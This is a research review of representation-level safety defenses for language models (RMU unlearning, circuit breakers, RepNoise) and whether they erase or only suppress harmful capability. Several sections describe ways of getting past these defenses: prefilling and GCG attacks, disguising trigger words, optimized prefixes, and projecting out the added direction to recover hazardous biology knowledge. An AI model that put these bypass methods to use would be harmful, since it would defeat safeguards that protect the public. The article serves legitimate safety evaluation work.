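# Do Representation-Level Defenses Remove Harmful Computation or Suppress It?

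## What these defenses change in a model, and what removal would mean

Representation-level defenses are safety training methods for large language models that target a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes between reading a prompt and producing a reply. Most safety training targets the reply instead. Developers train the model on refusals, or reward answers that human raters prefer, until it refuses most harmful requests. Jailbreaks, prompts written to get around refusals, often defeat this training, and anyone with the model's weights can undo it with brief further training.

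In 2024 researchers published three methods that change the activations instead. Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) drives the activations on hazardous text toward one large random vector. Representation rerouting (RR), the training method behind "circuit breakers", turns them away from their original direction. Representation noising (RepNoise) pushes them toward random noise. All three roughly preserve the activations on ordinary text, or at least the model's performance on it.

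Researchers disagree about whether these defenses remove harmful knowledge or ability from a model or only put it out of reach. If the ability is only blocked, someone who finds out how can remove the block, and a developer who has published the model's weights cannot recall them.

### The parts of a model involved

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a list of several thousand numbers and passes it through a stack of layers, 32 in many of the models discussed here. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which processes each position separately and seems to hold much of the model's factual knowledge. Both parts read from a running vector, called the residual stream, and add their results back to it. After the last layer, an output layer converts the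 residual stream into a probability for every possible next token.

A model's weights are numbers set during training that stay fixed when the model runs. The model uses them to compute new activations for each text. Its knowledge is stored in the weights and appears in the activations only when a suitable input triggers it.

An activation is a vector, which is like an arrow in a space with thousands of dimensions, and its length is called its norm. A direction is an arrow of length one in the same space. An activation's component along a direction can represent a concept or drive a behavior such as refusal. Cosine similarity measures how closely two arrows align, regardless of their lengths. It is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular (orthogonal).

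Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller collection of text. The trainer defines a loss, a number that is low when the model does what the trainer wants, and an algorithm adjusts the weights step by step to lower it. A variant called LoRA (low-rank adaptation) uses fewer computing resources. It freezes the original weight matrices and trains a small correction to each one. Each correction is the product of two thin matrices, so it can change the original matrix along only a few directions.

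All three defenses fine-tune the model using two collections of text. The forget set contains the text whose effects the defense should eliminate. The retain set contains text on which the model should stay as it was. The terms come from research on machine unlearning, which originally dealt with deleting private data from trained models.

### RMU: a fixed random vector in place of hazardous knowledge

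In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) wanted to remove knowledge useful for building weapons from language models, and they first needed a way to measure it. The published version of their benchmark, WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security. Each has four options, so guessing scores 25%. The questions cover precursors, neighbors and components of dangerous knowledge, because a public test of the dangerous knowledge itself would be hazardous. To check the proxy, the team set aside 122 biology questions that reviewers had judged too sensitive to release. Accuracy on those was similar to accuracy on the public questions, both before and after unlearning.

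Write *h*(*x*) for the original model's activation at a chosen layer on text *x*, and *h′*(*x*) for the activation of the model in training. Averaged over tokens and texts, the RMU loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RMU}} = \lVert h'(x_{\text{forget}}) - c\,\mathbf{u} \rVert^2 \;+\; \alpha\,\lVert h'(x_{\text{retain}}) - h(x_{\text{retain}}) \rVert^2 .$$

Here **u** is a random vector of length one, drawn once before training and then fixed. *c* sets the size of the target, and α sets how much the retain set counts. The forget term would reach zero only if every token of every hazardous text produced the same activation, *c*·**u**. The layer's output would then contain no information about the text's content. Real training stops short of zero, which is one reason it is debatable whether the defense removes the harmful computation or suppresses it. The retain term penalizes any change from the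 original activations on harmless text.

The vector **u** does not represent any concept. An earlier version of the method steered activations toward a direction meant to resemble a novice's understanding, but Li and colleagues found that the effect came from making the activations larger rather than from their direction. They attribute this to later layers having trouble processing activations of unusual size.

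RMU also changes only a small part of the model. For Zephyr-7B, an open chat model with seven billion parameters, the team applied the loss at layer 7 and updated only the MLP weights in layers 5, 6 and 7. All later layers kept their original weights, so if hazardous facts were stored there, RMU changed the input to those layers but left the stored facts in place.

The forget set contained the biology papers that question writers had drawn on and GitHub documents about offensive cybersecurity. The retain set was Wikitext, a collection of general encyclopedia text. The team had also gathered harmless biology and computing texts to use as retain data, but RMU worked better when the retain set was clearly different from the forget set. Training on similar text tended to restore what the forget term was suppressing.

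RMU lowered Zephyr-7B's accuracy on the biology questions from 63.7% to 31.2%, and on the cybersecurity questions from 44.0% to 28.2%. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%. Accuracy in chemistry, which the team left out of the unlearning, stayed at 45.8%. But accuracy also fell in neighboring subjects, from 52.4% to 25.9% (chance level) on MMLU's virology questions and from 65% to 45% on its computer security questions. RMU acts on whatever resembles the forget set, and introductory virology questions are quite similar to it.

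### RR: turning harmful activations at right angles

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, kept RMU's two-part plan and changed the target. They had tried a fixed random vector and found that it needed a lot of tuning; in one comparison the RMU loss failed to converge at all. Their alternative uses the original model's own activation as the thing to get away from:

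$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RR}} = c_s\,\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\cos(h(x_{\text{forget}}),\, h'(x_{\text{forget}}))\big) \;+\; c_r\,\lVert h'(x_{\text{retain}}) - h(x_{\text{retain}}) \rVert .$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. At the start of training the two models are identical, so the cosine is 1 and the forget term is at its highest. The term falls to zero once the new activation is perpendicular to the old one, and after that it no longer changes the activation. The loss doesn't specify the activation's final direction or length. In a space with thousands of dimensions, almost all directions are nearly perpendicular to any given vector, so many different activations would put the forget term at or near zero.

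The two weights shift as training proceeds. At step *t* out of *T*,

$$c_s = \alpha\left(1 - \frac{t}{2T}\right), \qquad c_r = \alpha\,\frac{t}{2T}.$$

During training, the forget term's weight falls from α to α/2, while the retain term's weight rises from zero to α/2. In effect, training first breaks the harmful activations and then increasingly repairs whatever else it has disturbed.

Zou and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Meta's eight-billion-parameter chat model, for only 150 steps, which took about 20 minutes on a single GPU. They measured the forget loss at layers 10 and 20 and placed LoRA corrections in all layers up to the 20th.

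Their forget set, which they call the circuit breaker set, consists of short harmful requests and answers written by a model without safety training. If the text opens with a harmful request, a well-behaved chat model's activations may reflect an impending refusal, and training would then scramble the refusal. They therefore deleted some requests and kept only the harmful answers, so that the model processes the answer as if it had already begun to comply. For Llama-3, they also added examples of refusals to the retain set, alongside ordinary conversations.

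### RepNoise: noise in place of a head start

RepNoise answers a different attacker. Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Noising*, assumed that the attacker has the weights and fine-tunes the model on harmful examples, and that the defender can do nothing after release. On their definition a defense succeeds if the attacker needs more training steps than he or she can afford. The loss has three parts:

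$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RepNoise}} = \ell_{\text{stability}} + \alpha\,\ell_{\text{noise}} - \beta\,\ell_{\text{ascent}} .$$

The stability term is the ordinary next-token prediction loss on harmless text, and lowering it keeps the model useful. The ascent term is the same loss on harmful text, but with a minus sign, so training makes the model worse at predicting harmful answers. The noise term measures how far the distribution of activations on harmful text is from Gaussian noise. If the activations had the same noise distribution for every harmful text, they would contain no information about which text produced them.

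Rosati and colleagues applied the noise and ascent terms at every layer, whereas RMU uses one layer and RR uses two. They trained on 10,000 harmful questions, each paired with a harmful answer and a safe one, and masked the tokens that the two versions share so that the question stays intact and only the harmful answer turns to noise. The main equation and the appendix pseudocode attach α and β to opposite terms, so the reported values of 1 and 0.001 alone are not enough to tell whether noise or ascent had the larger weight.

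To test the defense, they fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-chat on 10,000 harmful question-and-answer pairs and had a classifier score the answers for harmfulness from 0 to 1. The undefended model's score rose from 0.05 to 0.74, while the defended model's reached 0.12. They also reported that higher learning rates and more data could still break the defense, and that its performance depended on the training settings.

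The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) treats RepNoise as a change of objective, from keeping the visible output safe to eliminating the information an attacker could use to rebuild the harmful ability.

### Removal of what?

RMU targets hazardous knowledge, RR targets the generation of harmful answers, and RepNoise aims to make later harmful fine-tuning harder. A claim about whether one of them "removes" something has to specify what, because a test suited to one method can be irrelevant to another.

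Llama-3-8B-Instruct, for example, scored 65.6% on MMLU before RR training and 65.0% after it. RR's developers wanted this result, since they set out to stop the model from writing harmful answers, not to remove its knowledge of chemistry or biology. If the model could still answer multiple-choice questions about those subjects, that would not show that RR had failed.

RepNoise is the opposite case. Rosati and colleagues found that their training made the model neither safer nor less safe than the original chat model against jailbreaks and similar attacks at the time of use. Testing it only with adversarial prompts would therefore suggest that the defense has no effect.

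RMU's developers intended it for closed models, which users reach through a company's servers and which the company can unlearn just before deployment. Their scenario did not include fine-tuning after unlearning, but Li and colleagues tested it on a related model and reported that performance on the cybersecurity questions returned. This may be acceptable for a company that controls its own weights but, as they noted, not for a model that anyone can download.

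### What Zou and colleagues claimed in June 2024

Zou and colleagues made the boldest claim of removal, for their circuit breakers. They contrasted the method with input filters, which reduce a model's exposure to attacks, and with adversarial training, which patches particular weaknesses. They wrote that circuit breakers take away something "intrinsic" to models, "their ability to produce harmful outputs". Since the internal process behind a harmful answer does not depend on the attack that triggered it, a defense aimed at that process should hold against unforeseen attacks.

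They supported the claim with results on HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests and attack methods. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the average attack success rate fell from 38.1% to 3.8% across ten conditions, one of which was making the harmful request directly, without an attack. The drop was larger for some attacks, such as prefilling, in which the attacker writes the first words of a compliant answer and lets the model continue. Prefilling succeeded 84.9% of the time against the original model and 3.3% against the defended one. General ability hardly changed, although refusals of harmless requests rose from 2.2% to 6.2%. On Mistral-7B-Instruct, average attack success fell from 76.7% to 9.8%.

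These numbers are impressive for 20 minutes of training, but the debate they started has since moved on. The evidence is limited because every figure records only what the model wrote in a single exchange, and because none of the attacks altered the weights. Two of the attacks were unusually strong and went well beyond clever wording. One optimized the numbers fed into the first layer, and the other added directions to the activations while the model ran. But the attackers took those directions from a general contrast between harmful and harmless prompts, and did not look for what the defense itself had added to the model.

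The wording of the claim also shifts between removing harmful computation and interrupting it. In the same pages, Zou and colleagues describe the method as interrupting a harmful process. The name "circuit breaker" suggests the same thing, since a household circuit breaker stops the current but leaves the wiring in place.

### Two early views

In a 2024 forum discussion of RMU, one researcher suggested thinking of refusal as an implicit classifier in front of the model. If the classifier labels a prompt harmful, the model goes into a refusing mode. A jailbreak flips the label, and the harmful capability behind the classifier is still intact. On this account, unlearning and circuit breaking interfere with the capability itself, so it is unusable even when a prompt gets past the refusal. The researcher offered this as a personal way of distinguishing the terms and did not claim that others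 shared it.

Another participant, who had worked on RMU, was less certain whether it counted as unlearning. They thought it might be closer to robust refusal, and that "circuit breaking" might be a better label for it.

That doubt seems well founded, because the two pictures overlap. The losses for RMU and RR both reward a model for scrambling its activations on one kind of text and preserving them on another, which it can only do if something inside it tells the two kinds apart. So a defended model also contains an implicit classifier, but this one acts in the middle layers and disrupts the model's activations instead of triggering a refusal. The losses don't determine whether anything else in the model has changed.

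*Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* cites a study by Jain and colleagues which found that fine-tuning often adds only a thin "wrapper" around a model's existing capabilities, and that removing the wrapper restores the original behavior. RMU, RR and RepNoise are all fine-tuning methods, so this is another reason to be cautious about claiming that they remove harmful computation. They might be exceptions, since none of them trains on outputs alone, but that has to be shown.

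### Four senses of "removed"

Much of the disagreement comes from people using one word for four different findings. From weak to strong, they are:

- The model does not say it. Asked directly, or under attack, it produces a refusal, a wrong answer or gibberish.
- No decoder can read it. Someone with access to the activations trains a probe (a small classifier) on them, or applies the model's own output layer to them early, and still cannot extract the answer.
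- No simple change to the activations restores it. Deleting a direction or adding one while the model runs does not bring the ability back.
- Relearning it is no faster than learning it for the first time. The attacker who fine-tunes the defended model gets no head start over one who begins with a model that never had the ability.

A defense can pass one of these tests and fail the next. Suppose an early layer of a model looks up the answer to a yes-or-no question and writes it into the residual stream as +1 or −1 along some direction. A defense then adds a vector of length 100 along a perpendicular direction. Transformers rescale the stream before each layer, so the later layers receive the answer at about a hundredth of its usual strength, and the output is gibberish. The answer is gone from the output, but a probe can still read it from the residual stream because the sign along the first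 direction is as clear as before.

If the lookup instead happens in a layer after the vector is added, the question's signal is too weak to trigger it, so the model never computes the answer and a probe finds nothing. But the knowledge is still in the weights. Projecting the added direction out of the activations restores the signal to normal strength, and the lookup then runs and produces the answer. A probe's failure is therefore weaker evidence of removal than it sounds, because probes read activations, and the knowledge an attacker wants may be unused in the weights.

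Suppose finally that the defense edits weights to cut the connection between questions and a whole store of answers, instead of adding a vector. Projecting out a direction no longer helps an attacker, but fine-tuning on a handful of the questions may repair the connection. The answers to all the other questions then come back too, even though they weren't in the fine-tuning data. A model that had never stored those answers could not recover them this way.

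In real models too, whether unlearned knowledge appears recoverable can depend on which test is used. *Probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models*, a forum post, describes several recovery tests on models that had been through different unlearning methods. A test based on the refusal direction did not raise accuracy on the benchmark, while projecting out a direction raised it for only some of the methods.

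Rosati and colleagues define the second sense formally through mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Activations *Z* contain no information about output text *Y* when *I*(*Z*;*Y*) = 0. Rosati and colleagues use "removing information" to mean reducing *I*(*Z*;*Y*), not necessarily to zero, so a defense can remove information in their sense and still leave a good deal behind. Like a probe, the definition also concerns only activations, so it misses whatever the weights still store.

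The fourth sense matters most for a model whose weights are public, and it is the hardest to measure because it needs a baseline. The natural baseline is a model trained from the start without the harmful material, which is expensive to make. Rosati and colleagues tried a cheaper substitute, an untrained network with random weights, and put it through the same harmful fine-tuning. After 10,000 examples it scored 0.86 for harmfulness, above the 0.74 of the undefended chat model. They concluded that the control was not useful, since even an untrained network learns to mimic the harmful text with enough examples. A classifier that scores how harmful an answer looks cannot distinguish such mimicry from competence. Questions that have right and wrong answers, and that are held out of the fine-tuning data, distinguish the two much better.

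## What activations show when a defense takes effect

The implicit classifier in a model defended with RMU or RR may account for the whole effect of the training. According to the detector hypothesis, the model recognizes harmful content and then corrupts its own activations, while the capability behind them stays in the weights as it was. With *h*(*x*) for the original activation on text *x* and *h′*(*x*) for the defended model's,

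$$h'(x) \approx h(x) + g(x)\,\mathbf{v}(x).$$

Here *g*(*x*) is the detector's output, close to 0 for ordinary text and close to 1 for text that resembles the forget set. **v**(*x*) is a disturbance large enough to stop the later layers from working properly. In RMU it moves the activations for every hazardous text toward the same point, *c*·**u**, while in RR it can differ from text to text. The main rival explanation is that training damages the weights that store or retrieve harmful knowledge. A model could also have both a detector and some damage.

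The detector hypothesis leads to five predictions:

- Activations on harmful text change abruptly at the layers where training applied the loss, because the disturbance enters there.
- Earlier layers, and all layers on harmless text, hardly change, because *g*(*x*) is near zero.
- Harmless text containing words typical of the forget set also triggers the corruption, since vocabulary is the easiest thing for a detector to use.
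- When the detector misses a hazardous text, the model does about as well on it as the original model.
- A separate classifier attached to the original model protects it about as well as the defense does.

A sharp change in activations at the trained layers is weak evidence about whether a defense removes harmful computation or suppresses it, because training optimizes for that change directly and almost any successful run would produce it. The model's behavior when the detector misses is much stronger evidence, because if training had destroyed the knowledge, getting past the detector would not bring it back.

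### Cosines and norms under RR

Zou and colleagues examined when the defense takes effect in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They prefilled its answer with the opening words of a harmful set of instructions and compared the activations of the original and RR versions token by token. The activations hardly differed at layer 5. From layer 10 on, the cosine similarity and the norms changed sharply while the model was still reading the prefilled words, before it had generated anything.

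RR first applies its loss at layer 10, but the LoRA corrections in lower layers could have altered the activations much earlier. The activations show little disturbance at layer 5, which suggests that most of it arises between layers 5 and 10.

The growth in the norms is more surprising, because RR's loss does not ask for it. Zou and colleagues found that norms often rose dramatically once the circuit breaker had taken effect. A little geometry suggests why. If training adds a vector **v** perpendicular to the original activation *h*, the cosine similarity between the old activation and the new one is

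$$\cos(h,\, h+\mathbf{v}) = \frac{\lVert h\rVert}{\sqrt{\lVert h\rVert^2 + \lVert \mathbf{v}\rVert^2}} .$$

When **v** is ten times as long as *h*, the cosine is about 0.1. Adding a very large vector therefore nearly satisfies the loss while leaving the original activation intact within the sum. Rotating the activation without lengthening it would satisfy the loss equally well. The larger norms fit addition better than pure rotation, but the added vector could also cancel part of the original.

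The pattern varied from prompt to prompt. On Mistral-7B-Instruct, when the prefilled text disguised the spelling of a drug's name, the cosines dipped only slightly, and the norms in later layers rose only after the model had begun to write. Zou and colleagues say this late onset is common under attack, and that the model starts on harmful content but switches to meaningless output before it reveals anything useful. A detector that missed the disguised word and then responded to the model's own output would explain the delay. On another prompt, the norms grew at layer 20 but barely at layer 10.

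All of this evidence comes from plots of a few prompts on two models. The plots show that activations changed around the time the output failed, but they can't show that the change caused the failure.

Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, trained circuit breakers on four chat models and had a language model rate the fluency of their replies to plain harmful requests. Fluency fell close to zero for Qwen-2.5-7B and two sizes of Gemma-2, but not for Llama-3.1-8B. Refusals are fluent, so the first three models were mostly producing gibberish rather than refusing. A model that only lacked a piece of knowledge could still write a fluent wrong answer or admit that it did not know. The gibberish therefore suggests that the activations were corrupted, but it doesn't show whether the knowledge behind them survives.

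### One word is enough to trigger RMU

For RMU, the evidence of a trigger is much more direct. In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) examined the Zephyr-7B model that RMU's developers released. They measured how similar the activations of the tokens in a WMDP biology question were to one another at layer 7, where RMU applies its loss.

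In the RMU model, the first 22 tokens of the prompt had clearly different activations from one another, as tokens normally do. Starting with the next token, "vir", the first piece of "virulence", the activations were nearly parallel, with cosine similarities above 0.8, except for a few formatting tokens at the end of the prompt. The original model showed no such change. Łucki and colleagues compare this behavior to a step function, which jumps from zero to its full value at a threshold. Once a hazardous term appears, RMU distorts the activations of later tokens, including those of ordinary words.

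RMU changes only MLP weights, but attention still passes information about "virulence" to later positions, and the altered MLPs can presumably react to it at each one. By layers 20 and 31, the average similarity among tokens had fallen to around 0.3, so the later layers transform the noise considerably, but they don't undo it. When Łucki and colleagues prefilled part of a correct answer, the model still went on producing nonsense.

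Harmless questions that trigger RMU are easy to find. When asked how to protect oneself from bacteria, the RMU model began with sound advice about washing hands, then misspelled "sanitizer", drifted into meaningless sentences, and ended in fragments. Questions that mentioned viruses or pathogens had the same effect. Łucki and colleagues suspect a feedback loop in which a mildly suspicious question leads to an answer containing more suspicious words, each of which adds noise.

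A model that had only forgotten how pathogens become more dangerous should still be able to give basic hygiene advice. Li and colleagues found that RMU cut accuracy on introductory virology to chance, which could mean that training suppressed neighboring knowledge or damaged it along with its target. Damage doesn't explain why an answer would start well and then become incoherent, or why the model would break down at one particular word in the middle of a question.

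Łucki and colleagues also tried paraphrasing questions to avoid suspicious words and translating them into less common languages, and neither helped much. These trials were informal, but they suggest that the detector responds to more than a list of keywords.

*Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (Dang, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) generalizes this observation by comparing unlearning to a backdoor attack, in which someone poisons a model's training data so that a chosen trigger produces a chosen response. In this comparison, the forget set is the poisoned data, its tokens are the triggers, and the target activation is the response. A single token from the forget set in a harmless question can be enough to disrupt the answer, which affects ordinary users of an online service who have no wish to attack the model.

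They model the disruption as a small random error **ε** in the activation, with variance η in every direction. The error in the output is then roughly *J***ε**, where *J* is the matrix that gives the change in the output for each small change in the activation. The same noise therefore disrupts the output more where the model is more sensitive. To reduce this sensitivity, they add a little random noise to the activations on retain text during unlearning, so that the model learns to give the same output despite small disturbances. They report that this makes unlearned models considerably more robust to stray trigger words and preserves their performance on both the forget and retain tasks.

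A small error centered on zero is hard to reconcile with the jump that Łucki and colleagues saw, where every later token lined up with its neighbors. But they examined a question about virulence, while the small error came from general questions with forget-set tokens mixed in. RMU's detector may respond weakly to a stray forget-set token and fully to a hazardous passage.

Dang and colleagues conclude that unlearning methods "hide rather than erase" their target knowledge. The false alarms alone can't establish that, because they show only that a trigger exists, and training could have created the trigger while also destroying the knowledge. The account also covers methods that train only on a model's outputs, so sensitivity to trigger words may be a side effect of unlearning in general, not just of defenses that act on activations.

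### Why steered activations produce nonsense

An earlier paper by an overlapping group, Dang, Pham and colleagues, in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, explains what the later layers do with RMU's vector. It starts from an idealized case in which training has worked almost perfectly, so that every token of a hazardous text has the activation *c***u** + **ε**, where **ε** is a small random error with variance η in every direction. Let *f* stand for all the layers above the trained one and *W* for the output layer. For a small error, the scores that the model assigns to possible next tokens, called logits, are approximately

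$$W f(c\mathbf{u} + \boldsymbol{\varepsilon}) \;\approx\; W f(c\mathbf{u}) + W J \boldsymbol{\varepsilon},$$

where *J* now describes how *f* responds to small changes around *c***u**. The logits then follow a normal distribution with mean *W f*(*c***u**) and covariance η*WJJ*ᵀ*W*ᵀ. The mean contains nothing about the text. Whatever the question, the model chooses its next word from the same fixed scores plus noise.

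Dang and colleagues gave the original and RMU versions of Zephyr-7B all 3,260 biology and cybersecurity questions from WMDP. They had each version generate 30 tokens per question and recorded the highest logit at each step, a common measure of confidence. The RMU model's values were lower and less spread out than the original's, and roughly normally distributed.

The derivation explains the loss of information better than it explains the loss of confidence. It does not establish that the scores *W f*(*c***u**) must be low, so the lower confidence is known only from measurement. The paper also argues that a larger *c* makes the logits more random because it increases the variance of *c***u**. But **u** is the same for every text, so that variance describes differences between training runs, not between questions. In the experiments, activations on hazardous text aligned more closely with **u**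 as *c* rose from 1 to 10. Larger values also lowered WMDP accuracy faster, but they caused a marked drop on MMLU.

The same paper tested how much the vector's length matters by keeping *c* at 6.5 and applying RMU at each layer from the 3rd to the 31st. At layers 3 to 10, activations on forget text started with norms below 6.5. The norms grew toward 6.5 during training, and WMDP accuracy fell. From layer 11 on, the norms started above 6.5 and stayed there, the forget loss failed to converge, and unlearning was ineffective. A variant that set the target length to five times the original activation's norm worked at most layers. At layer 7, it lowered accuracy on the biology questions to 23.7%, compared with 28.8% for ordinary RMU, but MMLU accuracy also fell slightly further, to 55.0% compared with 56.8%. RMU seems to need a vector that is large relative to the layer's normal activations, as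 one would expect if it works by overwhelming the signal.

This also changes how to interpret an early result in RMU's favor, the failure of GCG, a standard attack that optimizes a string of tokens to add to a prompt. GCG chooses its tokens by estimating how each replacement would change the output. If the activation is nearly constant, no replacement appears to change anything, so GCG can't tell which tokens to choose. Dang and colleagues use this to explain RMU's robustness, while Łucki and colleagues conclude that noise makes standard GCG a misleading test. The second reading is safer, because an attack can fail for lack of a usable signal whether or not the model still has the knowledge.

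*Beyond forgetting* (Dang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) replaced RMU's target with *h*(*x*) + *c***λ**, the original activation plus a large multiple of a chosen direction **λ**. When **λ** was random, Zephyr-7B's accuracy on WMDP fell from 54.4% to 25.6%, about chance. This result is notable for the detector hypothesis because the target keeps the whole original activation and only adds to it, so the training objective did not require the model to erase anything. Training the model instead to delete the activation's component along a random direction lowered accuracy only to 50.2%.

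They then chose meaningful directions. To find one for truthfulness, they trained a classifier to separate activations on true and false answers and used its weights as **λ**. WMDP accuracy still fell to 28.2%, but the model's score on the single-answer questions in TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, rose from 39.0% to 44.9%. With the random vector, it was 38.4%. A direction leading from negative to positive sentiment had a larger effect. The original model correctly labeled 82.5% of sentences from negative film reviews, while the unlearned model labeled only 43.9% correctly and often called the rest positive. A model unlearned with a random direction labeled 77.1% correctly.

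Dang and colleagues see this as both a hidden risk and a possible tool, since whoever chooses the target vector can add another change in behavior along with the unlearning. The finding also counts against the prediction that little changes on harmless text. The added direction clearly affected how the model processed film reviews, which have nothing to do with pathogens or malware. Either the detector is partly active on ordinary text, or training slightly shifted the activations on all text. A random vector hides such leakage because a small shift in a meaningless direction has few visible effects.

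### When the detector misses

If the capability is intact behind the detector, a hazardous question that the detector misses should get a good answer. Łucki and colleagues tested this on RMU by disguising words in the WMDP biology questions. Disguising words at regular intervals made the model somewhat more likely to respond but did not significantly change its accuracy. They then used the model's activations to find the words that triggered the noise and disguised those. This brought the RMU model within 2.2 percentage points of the original model's accuracy on the same altered questions. The method also transferred to an RMU version of Mixtral, a larger model, where accuracy rose by up to 29%.

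This evidence is stronger than any activation plot. The researchers changed only the input, and the disguises could not have supplied the answers, so the knowledge needed for those questions must have survived in the RMU model.

They obtained a similar result with a modified version of GCG. It searched for a prefix that keeps the model from recognizing hazardous content, rather than a string that forces a particular answer. They optimized the prefixes on six questions that the original model had answered correctly and the RMU model had not. The best prefix raised the RMU model's accuracy across the biology questions from 29.9% to 53.9%, compared with 64.4% for the original model. Many prefixes made the model conversational again but left it confidently wrong, so a fluent reply doesn't prove that the knowledge has come back.

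Two findings suggest that the capability may not be perfectly intact. Łucki and colleagues also measured the RMU model's perplexity on the original model's continuations. Perplexity is higher when a model assigns a text lower probability. The RMU model's perplexity was about 1,600 times the original's on undisguised questions and about 16 times on disguised ones. The remaining gap may come partly from trigger words in the continuations, which were not disguised, and partly from real damage. A forum post by Arditi and Chughtai (2024), *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, describes RMU as mostly flooding the residual stream with "junk". In their experiments, removing the junk recovered much of the hazardous knowledge, but not all of it.

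The disguised questions also raised accuracy in models trained with DPO and NPO, two quite different methods that work on outputs, even though Łucki and colleagues had designed the disguises for RMU alone. Recognizing suspicious wording therefore seems to matter for those methods too, so evidence of a detector is not enough to show how RMU in particular blocks an answer.

### Replacing the defense with a separate detector

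A detector and a source of noise can also sit entirely outside the model, as in ECO (embedding-corrupted prompts), which Liu and colleagues built. A small separate language model detects whether a prompt concerns the material to be forgotten. If so, ECO adds noise to the numbers that represent the prompt's tokens before the main model receives them. The main model's weights don't change.

Łucki and colleagues acknowledge that ECO outperforms RMU and other methods on WMDP, but they exclude it from their experiments because they consider it no different from a safety filter, which does not fit their definition of unlearning. ECO by design removes nothing from the model, yet it scores better than RMU, which is meant to remove knowledge, so a low WMDP score is not evidence of removal.

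Zou and colleagues ran the corresponding comparison for RR. They trained a linear probe and a small MLP probe with two hidden layers on the original models' activations, using the same harmful and harmless texts as for RR. Each probe checked every token as the model generated it, at layer 16 in Mistral and at the final layer in Llama-3. If the probe flagged a token, the system stopped and returned a refusal. The researchers set the threshold so that, on a sample of 500 real conversations, the probes interfered with harmless requests about as often as RR did. The rates were 3.6% for the probes and 3.4% for RR on Mistral, and 6.2% for both on Llama-3.

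The table gives attack success rates in percent for the stronger MLP probe.

| Attack | Mistral, original | Mistral, probe | Mistral, RR | Llama-3, original | Llama-3, probe | Llama-3, RR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 57.8 | 12.5 | 4.9 | 12.4 | 5.8 | 1.2 |
| Handwritten jailbreaks | 77.4 | 5.2 | 6.8 | 8.3 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| TAP-T (prompts refined by another model) | 85.8 | 26.2 | 17.5 | 17.4 | 6.2 | 2.1 |
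| GCG | 88.7 | 14.6 | 11.2 | 44.5 | 9.1 | 2.5 |
| Optimized input embeddings | 92.1 | 13.0 | 15.7 | 80.4 | 12.2 | 9.6 |
| Average | 80.6 | 14.3 | 11.2 | 32.6 | 6.8 | 3.1 |

On Mistral, the MLP probe prevented 82% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, and RR prevented 86%. The probe did better than RR against handwritten jailbreaks and optimized embeddings. On Llama-3, RR did better in every comparison, and its average attack success rate was less than half the MLP probe's. The linear probe did worse than the MLP probe, with average attack success rates of 19.0% on Mistral and 9.0% on Llama-3.

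The comparison favors the probes because, as Zou and colleagues point out, the attackers did not know about the probes and did not try to evade them. But the optimizing attacks on RR were run against the defended model itself, including its circuit breaker. An attacker who targeted the probe would probably succeed more often than these figures suggest, so RR's real advantage may be larger.

Even so, the result makes the detector hypothesis more plausible for RR. The original models' activations already separate harmful from harmless text well enough for a tiny classifier to stop most attacks. RR training lasts only 150 steps, and it could use this existing information to trigger a disturbance instead of building a detector from nothing. But two defenses can perform similarly for different reasons, so the probe's success doesn't show how RR works.

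### Where the case for RR remains open

If RR relies on a detector, its protection should extend only to harms like those the detector was trained on. Zou and colleagues split their harmful examples into six categories, trained a separate Llama-3 model on each, and attacked every model with requests from all six. Protection was strongest within the training category and generally depended on how close the tested harm was to the training examples. Training on broad categories, such as harmful and illegal activities, protected against the other categories better than training on narrow ones, such as cybercrime. The choice of category mattered less for Mistral.

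This is evidence against the idea that RR removes a general ability to produce harmful output, because a model without that ability should fail at fraud as well as hacking. But erasing harmful skills topic by topic would produce the same pattern, so we can't tell from this experiment whether RR detects harmful content or removes harmful skills on the limited set of topics it covers.

Łucki and colleagues used disguised questions to get past RMU's detector and found most of the knowledge still usable, at least for multiple-choice biology questions. The detector hypothesis is therefore well established as an explanation for most of the accuracy lost under RMU, though other damage may account for some of it. They did not run the disguised questions on RR. The closest test there is Zou and colleagues' disguised drug name, which delayed the circuit breaker but didn't show how competent the model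 would have been if the breaker had never taken effect. RR's sharp onset, larger norms, broken prose and resemblance to a probe are all consistent with a detector, but each is also compatible with some removal. Telling the two apart requires taking the disturbance away and testing what the model can do.

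## What returns when the added direction is projected out

Removing the disturbance that RMU adds to the activations should bring back correct answers if the hazardous knowledge is still in place, but at best make the model fluent again if training destroyed that knowledge. Several researchers have tried this on RMU models and recovered much of the lost accuracy, in one case all of it, but the amount depends heavily on how they look for the disturbance.

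### How the test works

Researchers run the original model and the defended model on the same forget-set prompts and record the activations at a chosen layer, often at the last token of each prompt. They average the activations over the *n* prompts and subtract one average from the other. This difference in means estimates what the defense adds:

$$\mathbf{r} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} h'(x_i) \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} h(x_i), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{r}} = \frac{\mathbf{r}}{\lVert \mathbf{r} \rVert} .$$

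They then delete that direction while the defended model runs, and give it the benchmark again. The formula for this directional ablation, as stated in *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), is

$$h \;\leftarrow\; h - \hat{\mathbf{r}}\,\hat{\mathbf{r}}^{\top} h ,$$

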